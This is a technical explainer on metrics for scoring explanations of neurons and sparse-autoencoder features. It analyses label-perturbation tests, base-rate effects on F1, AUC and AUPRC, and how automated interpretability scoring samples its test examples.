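"Italian volcanoes" and "names of mountains" are examples of two general tests that Oikarinen and colleagues propose for metrics. Both tests make a correct explanation worse. The missing-labels test removes each of the concept's labels with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the concept's label to randomly chosen other inputs, doubling its number of labels on average, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

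When real explanations are wrong, they are often too narrow or too broad. If a polysemantic neuron fires for A or B, an explanation that mentions only A is too narrow. If a neuron fires only for flying birds, the explanation "birds" is too broad.

A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in every version of the tests. The 0.001 threshold is arbitrary, and Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest a stricter criterion that doesn't depend on it: the score must always fall by at least some fixed amount, however rare the unit is. The algebra below shows which metrics meet this criterion.

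Take a unit that matches its concept perfectly and fires with frequency $g$. We can write the cells of the confusion matrix as shares of all inputs. Before the change, TP is $g$, TN is $1-g$, and there are no errors. Adding labels leaves TP at $g$ but creates false positives with a share of $g$, so TN falls to $1-2g$. Four of the scores then become

$$\text{accuracy} = g + (1-2g) = 1-g$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1-2g}{1-g}\right) = 1 - \frac{g}{2(1-g)}$$

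$$F1 = \frac{2g}{2g+g} = \frac23 \qquad\qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{g}{g+g} = \frac12$$

In F1 and IoU, $g$ appears in every term and cancels out, so these metrics fall by the same amount for common and rare features. It doesn't cancel in accuracy and balanced accuracy, so those metrics fall less as $g$ gets smaller.

For missing labels, TP and FN are both $g/2$, FP is zero and TN is $1-g$. The table shows how far each score falls from its starting value of 1, on the metric's usual scale.

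| Metric | Fall with missing labels | Fall with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 1/2 |
| Recall | 1/2 | 0 |
| Accuracy | $g/2$ | $g$ |
| Balanced accuracy | 1/4 | $g/(2(1-g))$ |
| Mean activation difference | $g/(2-g)$ | 1/2 |
| F1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| IoU | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AUPRC | $(1-g)/2$ | 1/2 |
| Pearson correlation | $1-\sqrt{(1-g)/(2-g)}$ | $1-\sqrt{(1-2g)/(2(1-g))}$ |
| Cosine similarity | 0.29 | 0.29 |

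With extra labels, a unit that fires on 10% of inputs has a Pearson correlation of 0.67. As $g$ shrinks, the correlation approaches $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71, so the drop approaches 0.29 rather than zero. Oikarinen and colleagues report a drop of about half that, 0.146, because they rescale correlations from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] before comparing metrics.

Pearson correlation does use true negatives, so it may seem surprising that it doesn't go the way of accuracy. Crall (2023) explains why in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*. For yes/no data, Pearson correlation is the same as the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a standard score for classifiers. If the unit fires on $u$ of $N$ inputs and the explanation covers $v$ of them, it can be written as

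$$r = \frac{N\cdot TP - uv}{\sqrt{uv\,(N-u)(N-v)}}$$

Extra true negatives raise $N$ but leave TP, $u$ and $v$ unchanged. If we divide the top and bottom by $N$ and let $N$ grow without limit, what remains is

$$r \to \frac{TP}{\sqrt{uv}} = \sqrt{\frac{TP}{v}\cdot\frac{TP}{u}} = \sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$$

Crall proves this in the proof-checking language Lean, and also found that ecologists had noted it earlier. Ecologists measure how often two species occur at the same sites, and they don't want a comparison of two meadow flowers to change because someone adds a swamp where neither grows. Similarly, adding a million tokens of recipes to the test text shouldn't make a bad explanation of a volcano feature look better.

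### Why AUC behaves like balanced accuracy

AUC and balanced accuracy have identical scores in the volcano table, and this is true of any explanation that answers only yes or no. Such an explanation has a single useful cutoff, so its ROC curve consists of two straight lines. They run from the bottom-left corner to the point given by its false-positive rate and recall, and from there to the top-right corner. The area underneath is

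$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1+\text{recall}-\text{FPR}}{2}$$

Since $1-\text{FPR}$ is the share of silent inputs correctly left out, this is balanced accuracy. *Immune Centroids Oversampling Method for Binary Classification*, a paper on training classifiers with imbalanced data, uses the same formula for AUC.

AUC should therefore also fall by $g/(2(1-g))$ in the extra-labels test. For a unit that fires on 10% of inputs, that is 0.0556, which matches the figure for balanced accuracy in the simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues. But their simulated figure for AUC is 0.0844, and at every frequency they tested it is about 1.5 times the formula's value. At a frequency of 49.9% they report a fall of 0.756, which would put the AUC at 0.24. That can't be right under their definition, which counts ties as half, because the altered explanation still covers every firing, so its recall is 1 and its AUC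 is at least 0.5. The discrepancy doesn't affect whether AUC passes, because the fall shrinks to zero as $g$ does in both the formula and the simulations.

AUC can do better with graded scores if they rank volcanoes above other mountains. But with yes/no explanations, it is biased toward very broad ones. The explanation "Italian volcanoes" has an AUC of 0.75. An explanation that covers all the volcanoes gets the same AUC even if it also covers half of all the other tokens, which is about 500,000 false positives.

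### A low false-positive rate can still mean low precision

The extra-labels test adds only as many false positives as there are firings, and a vague explanation can easily add more. Suppose someone explains the volcano feature as "geographical names", which fits all 100 firings and 0.1% of the 999,900 silent tokens. The false-positive rate is only 0.1% and the AUC is 0.9995, but there are about 1,000 false positives. Only 100 of the roughly 1,100 tokens that fit the explanation activate the feature, so precision is about 9%.

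Williams (2020) gives the general relation in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*. With $g$ as the share of positives, it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{recall} + \text{FPR}\,\dfrac{1-g}{g}}$$

The factor $(1-g)/g$ is the number of silent inputs for each firing. For the volcano feature it is 9,999, so even a tiny false-positive rate has a large effect. In the next table, recall stays at 1 and the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%; only how often the feature fires changes.

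| Firing frequency | Precision | F1 | Pearson correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| 1% | 91% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.9995 |
| 0.01% | 9.1% | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.9995 |
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.9995 |

For a rare feature, then, a high AUC is compatible with almost any precision.

### Comparing features that fire at different rates

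The same table can also be used to argue against F1, which falls from nearly 1 to 0.02 even though recall and the false-positive rate are the same in every row. Researchers in other fields have criticized this sensitivity to the base rate, the share of inputs that are positive. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) kept the score distributions of simulated classifiers fixed and varied only the ratio of positives to negatives. AUC stayed the same, while AUPRC changed drastically. At a single point on the ROC curve, precision fell from 0.87 with nine negatives per positive to 0.39 with 99.

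If an evaluator tests two explanations of the same feature on the same text, the base rate is the same for both and can't distort the comparison.

Comparing scores across features is harder, and here the objection is partly right. It depends on the false-positive rate being the stable measure of quality. That makes sense for a medical test, which should wrongly flag about the same share of healthy people in any town. But two features have different explanations, and there's no particular reason for these to have equal false-positive rates. If one explanation covers ten wrong tokens for every right one and the other covers one wrong token for every ten right ones, the first is less informative and should have a lower F1. When errors grow in proportion to firings, as in the label tests, F1 doesn't depend on how often the feature fires.

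The objection is much stronger when the false positives come from the labelling. Suppose a language model labels the tokens that name volcanoes, and wrongly includes 0.1% of other tokens. The correct explanation of the volcano feature then gets an F1 of 0.17, while an equally correct explanation of a feature that fires on 1% of tokens gets 0.95. A low F1 for a rare feature is therefore a reason to inspect a sample of the supposed false positives before rejecting the explanation.

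One of several corrections researchers have tried is to recalculate precision with a fixed ratio of positives to negatives. Williams shows how to do this from recall and the false-positive rate. But if we assume that the volcano feature fires on half of all tokens, "geographical names" gets an F1 of 0.9995, which is the same problem AUC has. The same calculation can also be used to estimate precision on a different dataset. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends estimating recall and the false-positive rate on a convenient test set, then computing precision for the ratio of interest. An evaluator who tested the volcano feature on geology textbooks could estimate its precision on ordinary text this way, provided that both rates stay the same there.

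Another correction rescales precision and recall against a baseline that labels every input positive. Williams shows that the resulting "precision gain" equals $1-\text{FPR}/\text{recall}$, which is independent of the base rate. Precision gain is 0.9999 for "names of mountains", and the corresponding "recall gain" is 0.9999 for "Italian volcanoes". So for a rare feature, these measures can stay close to 1 even when errors substantially lower precision or recall.

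Richardson and colleagues tried simpler adjustments to AUPRC, such as subtracting the random baseline or dividing by it. None removed the effect of the base rate, because the size of that effect depends on how good the classifier is. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), which studies features that are either on or off, reports both ordinary and frequency-adjusted F1, since firing frequencies in such studies differ by orders of magnitude. Reporting both is sensible given the trouble with adjusted scores, but reporting precision, recall and firing frequency together is more informative.

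### Is AUPRC better than AUC for rare events?

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At a cutoff that found 500 of the positives, one classifier produced 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Its precision fell from about 75% to 25%, but its ROC curve didn't change.

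They also reanalysed tools that search genomes for microRNA genes, using one test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the best AUC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUC, 0.772, but about twice the AUPRC, 0.106. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.008, so both tools did better than chance. But the choice of metric changes which of the two ranks higher, as well as how high their scores are.

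In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues dispute that imbalance by itself makes AUPRC the better metric for comparing models, a general rule many people have drawn from such results. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that state the rule. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim.

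Their main argument is mathematical. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen positive, here a firing input, and let $P(s>t)$ be the share of all inputs with a higher score. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-g)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(s>t)}\right]$$

Both metrics average the false-positive rate over the positives, using each positive's score as the cutoff. AUPRC also divides each rate by the share of inputs that score above the cutoff, so errors near the top of the ranking count for more. McDermott and colleagues show this by correcting one mistake at a time, swapping a negative with the positive ranked directly below it. Every such swap raises AUC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more if the pair is higher in the ranking.

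For the volcano feature, correcting the order of any one pair of tokens raises AUC by about one hundred-millionth. The gain in AUPRC depends on where the mistake is in the ranking. Correcting the order of the top two tokens raises AUPRC by 0.005, but correcting a mistake that involves the hundredth volcano token, at rank 1,001, raises it by about one millionth.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUC when nobody knows how the model will be used or when missed positives are especially harmful, and AUPRC for information retrieval or when false positives are harmful. They also warn that AUPRC favours groups in which positives are more common. They simulated two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1%. Selecting models by AUPRC improved the first group's results and, in the more realistic version of the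 simulation, made the second group's worse. A feature evaluator could have a similar problem if volcano names are common in textbooks and rare in novels, because AUPRC would mostly favour explanations that work well on the textbooks.

The argument is correct, but it supports AUPRC for most explanations of rare features. A reader of the explanation "names of mountains" wants to know where the feature fires, and each false positive matters in proportion to the number of tokens the explanation covers. This is much closer to information retrieval than to a comparison with no known purpose. Suppose a feature fires only on 100 volcanoes, and a language model scores 100 ordinary mountains slightly higher than the volcanoes and all other tokens lower. The 100 highest-scoring tokens are all wrong, yet AUC is 0.9999, while AUPRC is about 0.3. Recall or AUC is more relevant when the aim is to find every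 firing.

AUC ranks "names of volcanoes" above "names of mountains" by only 0.00005. If the labeller misses one of the 100 volcanoes, AUC falls by 0.005, which is 100 times as much. McDermott and colleagues also argue that a high AUC is harmless as long as the metric ranks models correctly, but here one labelling error could reverse the ranking.

AUC becomes noisy when there are few positives. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) scored random predictions at many class ratios. AUC stayed near 0.5 on average, but a single run could reach about 0.75 by chance. F1 and MCC usually stayed within 0.05 of their averages.

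Richardson and colleagues suggest calculating AUC only over low false-positive rates, for instance up to 10%. This works well when positives are moderately rare. But for the volcano feature, a 10% false-positive rate still allows 99,990 false positives, and "names of mountains" scores 0.9997 after the usual rescaling. Lowering the limit to 0.02% reduces its score to 0.875, but a limit that low makes sense only because the feature fires on 0.01% of tokens. The limit has to change with firing frequency, so the scores of different features are not directly comparable.

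Reporting both AUC and AUPRC takes little extra work. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study on detecting a heart condition, selects models by average precision, a form of AUPRC, and also reports AUC. It also points out that rarity doesn't cap average precision, because a perfect ranking scores 1 at any base rate.

### Large activations can dominate a correlation

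Pearson correlation passes both label tests when every firing has the same strength, as in those calculations. Real activations vary, and a few very large ones can determine the result. Suppose 99 of the volcano feature's firings have a value of 1 and one, at the word "Vesuvius", has a value of 100. The explanation "names of volcanoes" then has a correlation of only about 0.20 with the feature. An explanation that covers just that one token reaches 0.995, although it misses 99% of the firings.

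The outlier only has to be more than 11 times as large as the other firings for the one-token explanation to score higher. This is reasonable if large activations matter more, since a feature's value determines how much it adds to the SAE's reconstruction. But the score doesn't measure how well an explanation predicts when the feature fires. Recomputing the correlation with each activation recorded only as fired or not shows whether a handful of tokens is responsible for the score.

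Spearman correlation limits the effect of outliers, because the largest value just gets the highest rank. For rare features, its result depends on how the software ranks ties. The volcano feature has 999,900 tied zeros. If they all get the same average rank, Spearman correlation on yes/no data equals Pearson correlation and works well. If they get different ranks in order of appearance, two lists can seem to agree just because their zeros are in the same order. Oikarinen and colleagues found that Spearman correlation barely changes for rare units in either label test, which suggests that their simulation gave tied inputs different ranks.

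Averaging ties doesn't help with units that have a different value on every input, as many GELU neurons do. If such a neuron's highest values are exactly on the inputs with the concept, the Spearman correlation with a yes/no explanation is

$$\sqrt{3g(1-g)}$$

At $g$ = 0.01%, that is about 0.017, even though the explanation is perfect. Nearly all the ranks reflect differences between inputs without the concept, which the explanation is not meant to predict. The same problem arises with an SAE feature if a language model gives a slightly different score to each token where the feature is inactive.

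Cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to every activation, while Pearson correlation doesn't, because it subtracts the means. If we add 1 to the volcano feature's value on every token, its cosine similarity with "names of volcanoes" drops from 1 to 0.02, while its similarity with "every token" is 0.99995. Yet the addition is unimportant, since the next layer of a network could cancel it with a different constant. Oikarinen and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they added 1 to the activations of real neurons. SAE features are safer because they are exactly zero on most tokens, but a neuron with a large average activation can get a misleading score.

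### F1 and IoU need a firing threshold

F1 and IoU avoid the outlier problem by treating all firings alike, but they need a threshold for what counts as firing. Zero is the natural choice for SAE features, and *SynthSAEBench* uses it to compute precision, recall and F1. Zero can be too low if the SAE produces many weak activations. Suppose the volcano feature also had tiny positive values on 900 unrelated tokens. With a threshold of zero, "names of volcanoes" would cover only 100 of 1,000 firings, and its F1 would be 0.18. Raising the threshold to just above the weak values would increase its F1 to 1.

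Both scores are correct, because the explanation accurately describes when the feature is strongly active but does not cover its weak activity. Reporting F1 at two or three thresholds shows this difference, which a single score would hide.

For neurons without a natural zero, Oikarinen and colleagues instead count a fixed share of the highest activations as firings. For each metric, they use the share that works best on a small set of neurons. A share that suits most units can be badly wrong for a rare one. If the top 5% of tokens count as firings, the volcano feature has 50,000 firings, and its value is zero on all but 100 of them. The explanation "names of volcanoes" then has an F1 of 0.004. A share that is too small also lowers the F1. If only the top 10 tokens count, the other 90 tokens where the feature is active are treated as false positives, and the explanation's F1 is 0.18.

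AUPRC and AUC need no threshold on the explanation's scores, but in the form used here they still need one on the unit's activations, to separate inputs where the unit fires from those where it doesn't. Using the unit's activations to predict the concept instead removes that threshold too. It also changes which errors AUC misses. Reversed AUC hardly falls with missing labels when the concept is rare, but it falls by a quarter with extra labels. Pearson correlation needs no threshold on either the scores or the activations, but it is sensitive to outliers.

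## How the metrics performed on real networks

The algebra assumes that a unit matches its concept perfectly and is either on or off. Real units make mistakes and fire with varying strength, so a metric that passes the label tests in the algebra could still fail them on a trained network. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran both tests for 18 metrics on eight groups of units from vision and language models.

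Four groups come from image classifiers. Two are final layers, where each neuron is trained to detect one class, and two are hidden layers. The networks were trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs of objects and animals, or Places365, which contains photographs of places. In one ImageNet network, Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 units for broader categories to the 1,000 class neurons.

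Two more groups detect 112 attributes of birds, such as wing colour. One comes from a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts before it classifies an image. The other consists of linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations of the image model CLIP. The last two groups are output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, where each neuron predicts one of the 500 most common tokens.

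In six of the eight groups, the correct concept for every unit is known because the unit was trained to detect it. Hidden neurons have no such target, so Oikarinen and colleagues assigned each one the class or broader category with the highest IoU, counting the top 0.5% of activations as firings. Choosing concepts by IoU may give IoU and F1 a small advantage in the hidden layers.

### Which metrics passed

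For each metric, the table shows the average share of real units whose score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this share is over 90% in both tests. "Reversed" means that the unit's activations predict the concept.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
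| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Reversed AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fail |
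| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |

The other four metrics also failed. They are the reversed versions of balanced accuracy and AUC, and two correlations calculated on a sample with too many strong activations.

Removing labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so whether it rises or falls for a particular unit is mostly luck. A figure near 50% therefore doesn't show that a metric partly works.

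The two borderline metrics are reversed AUPRC and WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information). Reversed AUPRC passes on real units, but in simulations it hardly changes when extra labels are added for a unit that fires on half of all inputs. At a firing frequency of 1% or less it falls by almost 0.5, so this weakness doesn't affect rare features. WPMI rewards an explanation for covering the firings and penalises it for covering many inputs overall. The evaluator chooses the size of the penalty. With some choices WPMI passes both tests, and with others it completely fails to detect extra labels, as it did for both GPT-2 models.

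Metrics with opposite weaknesses can be combined. Balanced accuracy doesn't detect extra labels and its reversed version doesn't detect missing ones, but their harmonic mean passed both tests in simulations and on the two groups of real units that Oikarinen and colleagues tried. They consider such combinations promising but want more testing before anyone relies on them.

### Failures appear when concepts become rare

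A metric can pass in one group of units and fail in another. Each bird attribute appears in at least 5% of images, while an average Places365 class covers about 0.27% and an ImageNet class 0.1%. The next table shows the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001 when extra labels were added, alongside the fall in balanced accuracy predicted by the earlier formula, $g/(2(1-g))$.

| Units | Predicted fall in balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC | F1 |
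|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird attributes, bottleneck model | at least 0.026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Places365 classes, final layer | about 0.0014 | 99.4% | 59.4% | 98.9% |
| ImageNet classes, final layer | 0.0005 | 0% | 17.5% | 100% |

Balanced accuracy goes from almost always passing to never passing as the predicted fall drops below 0.001. The formula predicts the outcome even though these units aren't perfect. For the GPT-2 neurons, balanced accuracy fell by enough to pass in fewer than 10% of cases.

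The choice of 0.001 as the limit therefore affects whether metrics near it pass. With a limit of 0.0001, balanced accuracy would pass both tests on the ImageNet final layer, but it would still fail for the volcano feature, where the predicted fall is only 0.00005. Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU pass on the ImageNet final layer with limits of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried removing a quarter or two thirds of the labels instead of half, and adding a third as many or twice as many instead of an equal number. The same five metrics stayed above 90% in every version.

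### Where F1 and IoU fell short

The averages don't show a poor result in the final layer of the Places365 network, where F1 and IoU fell for just 56.8% of neurons when labels were missing, and AUPRC fell for 84.4%. On the project's web page, Oikarinen and colleagues describe the rule as requiring a metric to fall at least 90% of the time in each setting. By that rule, only Pearson and cosine pass.

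The firing threshold is probably the cause, because the share of top activations that counts as firing can be very small. Suppose only four images count as firings, and all four are among the 100 labeled with the concept. F1 is then 8/104, or 0.077. If half the labels are removed at random, 50 labeled images remain, including two of the four firings on average, and F1 is 4/54, or 0.074.

Random variation can easily hide that drop. Most of the tests removed labels only once per unit, and if three of the four firings happen to keep their labels, F1 rises. With these numbers, F1 would fall by more than 0.001 in about 55% of draws, which is close to the observed figure. Recall doesn't have this problem because it drops whenever any firing loses its label.

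This weakness comes more from the threshold than from F1, and setting the threshold to zero avoids it for most SAE features. But F1 could be just as insensitive if an evaluator counts only a feature's few strongest activations.

### Real categories instead of random labels

Errors in real explanations are rarely random. Someone who describes a neuron for one breed of dog too broadly will probably say "dog", which adds images of other breeds but not of unrelated objects. To check whether this matters, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They replaced each ImageNet class with the smallest category that contains it, and each broader category with its largest subcategory.

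The conclusions about the main metrics didn't change. F1 fell for 91.8% of units with real subcategories and 97.4% with random removal, while Pearson correlation fell for all units in both cases. With real broader categories, F1, IoU, Pearson, cosine and AUPRC all fell for more than 99% of units.

Some of the failing metrics did better with real broader categories than with random extra labels. Balanced accuracy, for example, fell for 64.5% of units with the real categories and for none with the random labels. This may be because a real category is often more than twice as large as the class it replaces, so it adds more false positives. In the earlier test on the full ImageNet final layer, balanced accuracy fell for 24% of units when the number of labels was doubled and for 64% when it was tripled.

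### Ranking the correct concept above wrong ones

The label tests compare a correct explanation only with a damaged copy of itself. Evaluators often have to choose among many different explanations, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each metric ranks correct explanations above wrong ones.

Each metric scored units with known concepts against every concept in a list. A layer with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 classes gives a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. The pairs were then ranked by score, and the metric's result was the AUPRC of that ranking. AUPRC was also one of the metrics tested, but that is a separate use. A metric that ranks every correct pair above every wrong pair gets 1, while random scores would get about 0.001.

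The caption of the paper's summary table gives eight settings for this experiment, but the table's averages match the ten settings in the detailed results, so the figures below are averages over ten. The last two columns show the ImageNet final layer with and without the broader categories.

| Metric | Average of ten settings | ImageNet classes only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
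| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| WPMI | 0.800 | 0.999 | 0.757 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.999 | 0.746 |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 | 0.999 | 0.786 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 |
| Reversed AUPRC | 0.690 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
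| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

The metrics that passed the label tests also have the highest averages here, but precision averages only 0.010 less than F1. These results are therefore weaker evidence for F1 than the label tests are.

The ImageNet columns help explain why the gap is so small. Every ImageNet class has the same number of images, and the evaluator treats the same number of each neuron's top activations as firings. With both totals fixed, the number of true positives determines the rest of the confusion matrix. Accuracy, precision, recall, balanced accuracy and F1 therefore rank the pairs in the same order, so this kind of experiment can't distinguish between the metrics.

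Adding the broader categories breaks the tie, because concepts now differ in size. Recall drops from 0.999 to 0.083, because a broader concept can score as high as the right one. This version is more realistic for SAE features, since candidate explanations for a feature can cover anything from a handful of tokens to most of a text.

The rankings also varied with the source of the labels. In three of the ten settings, the image-and-text model SigLIP supplied the concept labels, and AUPRC ranked first in all three, ahead of Pearson correlation. In the seven settings with human or exact labels, Pearson ranked first in five and never lower than third. Researchers usually have a language model label the inputs for SAE features, so the SigLIP settings may be the better guide for SAEs. However, three settings from two image networks are a small sample.

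### Cosine similarity depends on the average activation

Cosine similarity has the second-highest average in the ranking experiment and passes both label tests, but adding a constant to every activation can ruin it, as the volcano example showed. Oikarinen and colleagues measured this effect by adding 1 to every activation in the bird bottleneck model and rerunning the ranking experiment. The result for cosine similarity fell from 0.899 to 0.044, while the other metrics' results did not change.

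Those figures come from the paper's table, but its text reports a fall from 99.07% to 0.93% for the same experiment. The table is more likely to be right, because the detailed results for this model also list a starting value of 0.899 for cosine similarity. Both versions show a steep fall, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation instead.

### How far the evidence reaches

Cosine similarity illustrates why passing the label tests isn't enough. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, a metric that fails the tests shouldn't be trusted by itself, but one that passes may still have other flaws. For instance, the tests wouldn't reveal that a few very large activations can dominate a Pearson correlation.

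The ranking experiment is narrower because it needs units with known concepts. It mostly uses final-layer neurons, plus the bottleneck neurons and linear probes, all of which were trained to match a named concept. Hidden neurons and SAE features often match no single concept well, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that the ranking results may not apply to them.

None of the units were SAE features, and the language-model experiments weren't designed for very rare units. Oikarinen and colleagues used 204,800 tokens of web text and included only common output tokens so that they would have enough positive examples. A feature as rare as the volcano feature would fire only about 20 times in a sample of that size.

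The case for using the same metrics on SAE features therefore rests mainly on algebra and on simulations with firing frequencies as low as 0.01%. This argument is strong because each metric is calculated from just two lists of numbers, using the same formula for neurons and SAE features. But the simulated units match their concepts perfectly and always fire with the same strength, so they can't show how the metrics handle a real feature with weak, noisy activations.

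### Later work

In a follow-up paper, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) call the two label tests a good starting point that still lacks rigorous theory. They studied how quickly a metric's estimate approaches its true value as the number of inputs grows. In one simulation, where a neuron fired on 5% of inputs and the concept appeared on 0.1%, accuracy converged fastest, although it fails both label tests. Reversed AUC converged much more slowly than IoU.

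Precision, which Yan and colleagues call recall, was also slow to estimate because only one input in 1,000 contains the concept. At this frequency, their error bound for reversed AUC is about 32 times as wide as their bound for accuracy. Accuracy is therefore easier to estimate, but a metric that is easy to estimate can still be useless for comparing explanations.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a new method for explaining neurons in image models. An existing benchmark scores such methods by reversed AUC and mean activation difference. Because neither metric passes both label tests, the paper also reported Pearson correlation. For both networks trained on Places365, the new method had the best AUC, but an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, had the best correlation.

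The correlations were also very low. On one ImageNet network, the paper's method had an average AUC of 0.97 but an average correlation of about 0.08. Some of this gap arises because the AUC compares generated images with ordinary ones, while the correlation uses SigLIP's scores on ordinary images alone. Even so, the AUC alone would make the explanations look nearly perfect.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) provides a little direct evidence from SAE features, which it compares with known attributes of the recommended items. Correlation reflected how well a feature matched an attribute better than AUC did, because AUC could favour features that also fire on many items without the attribute. According to the algebra, reversed AUC should miss this error, but the comparison was an informal observation, not a controlled test.

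The closest later audit of SAE metrics, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), covers scores for whole SAEs. Chanin checked several *SAEBench* scores against artificial data with known features. He couldn't do this for automated interpretability scoring, in which one language model explains a feature and another predicts where it fires, because that method requires real text, which the artificial data don't contain.

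## How the choice of test examples hides errors on rare features

Automated interpretability scoring uses real text, but usually with a higher share of firing examples than occurs naturally. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, a small random sample will probably contain no firings, so researchers add firing examples, which takes less compute than testing a much larger sample. The score then measures how well an explanation performs on a mixture in which firings are common, where even a very poor explanation of a rare feature can look almost perfect.

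### How automated scoring works

The procedure in *SAEBench* is typical. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses it and describes the steps. For each feature, the evaluator collects 29 short windows of text. Twelve surround the feature's strongest activations. Seven are sampled from activations below the very strongest, with stronger ones more likely to be chosen. The other ten are chosen at random.

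A language model reads ten of the strongest windows and five of the weighted ones, with the firing tokens in brackets, and writes a short explanation. A token counts as firing if its activation exceeds 1% of the feature's maximum. The other 14 windows (two strongest, two weighted and ten random) form the test. The model, now acting as a judge, receives the explanation and the 14 windows, shuffled and without brackets, and lists the windows where it predicts the feature will fire. The score is the share of windows it classifies correctly. Karvonen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, as the judge.

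This test is a version of detection, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed along with a related test, fuzzing, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, the judge decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a 32-token text. In fuzzing, some of the tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. A judge that knows which words matter but not in which contexts can therefore do well at fuzzing and badly at detection. One feature had a fuzzing score of 0.90 and a detection score of 0.43 because its explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, fitted the tokens but was too vague about the contexts.

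Both tests are cheaper than simulation, an older method in which the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires at every token. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 texts per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 with detection and $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation. The lower cost let them test each explanation on 100 texts where the feature fires and 100 where it doesn't. They drew ten of the firing texts from each tenth of the feature's activations, from weakest to strongest.

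Testing explanations on weak activations as well as strong ones exposes those that are too narrow. For one feature, a model given only the strongest examples wrote an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things. A model given examples of all strengths wrote one that also included "buff" and "Buffy". A test on the strongest examples alone would have missed this problem. Across the full range of activations, the first explanation scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, while the second scored 0.95 and 0.93.

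Broader sampling doesn't always help the model that writes the explanation. For a feature about food, the strongest examples led to a clear explanation that scored 0.89 in both fuzzing and detection. Examples chosen at random from those where the feature fired led to a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

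### Test sets in papers from 2026

Small, artificial mixtures are still common. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the *SAEBench* procedure, but lists a test set of two strongest, ten weighted and two random texts. This may be an error in the description, since it swaps the usual numbers of weighted and random texts. If the description is accurate, 12 of the 14 texts contain firings, compared with about four in *SAEBench*.

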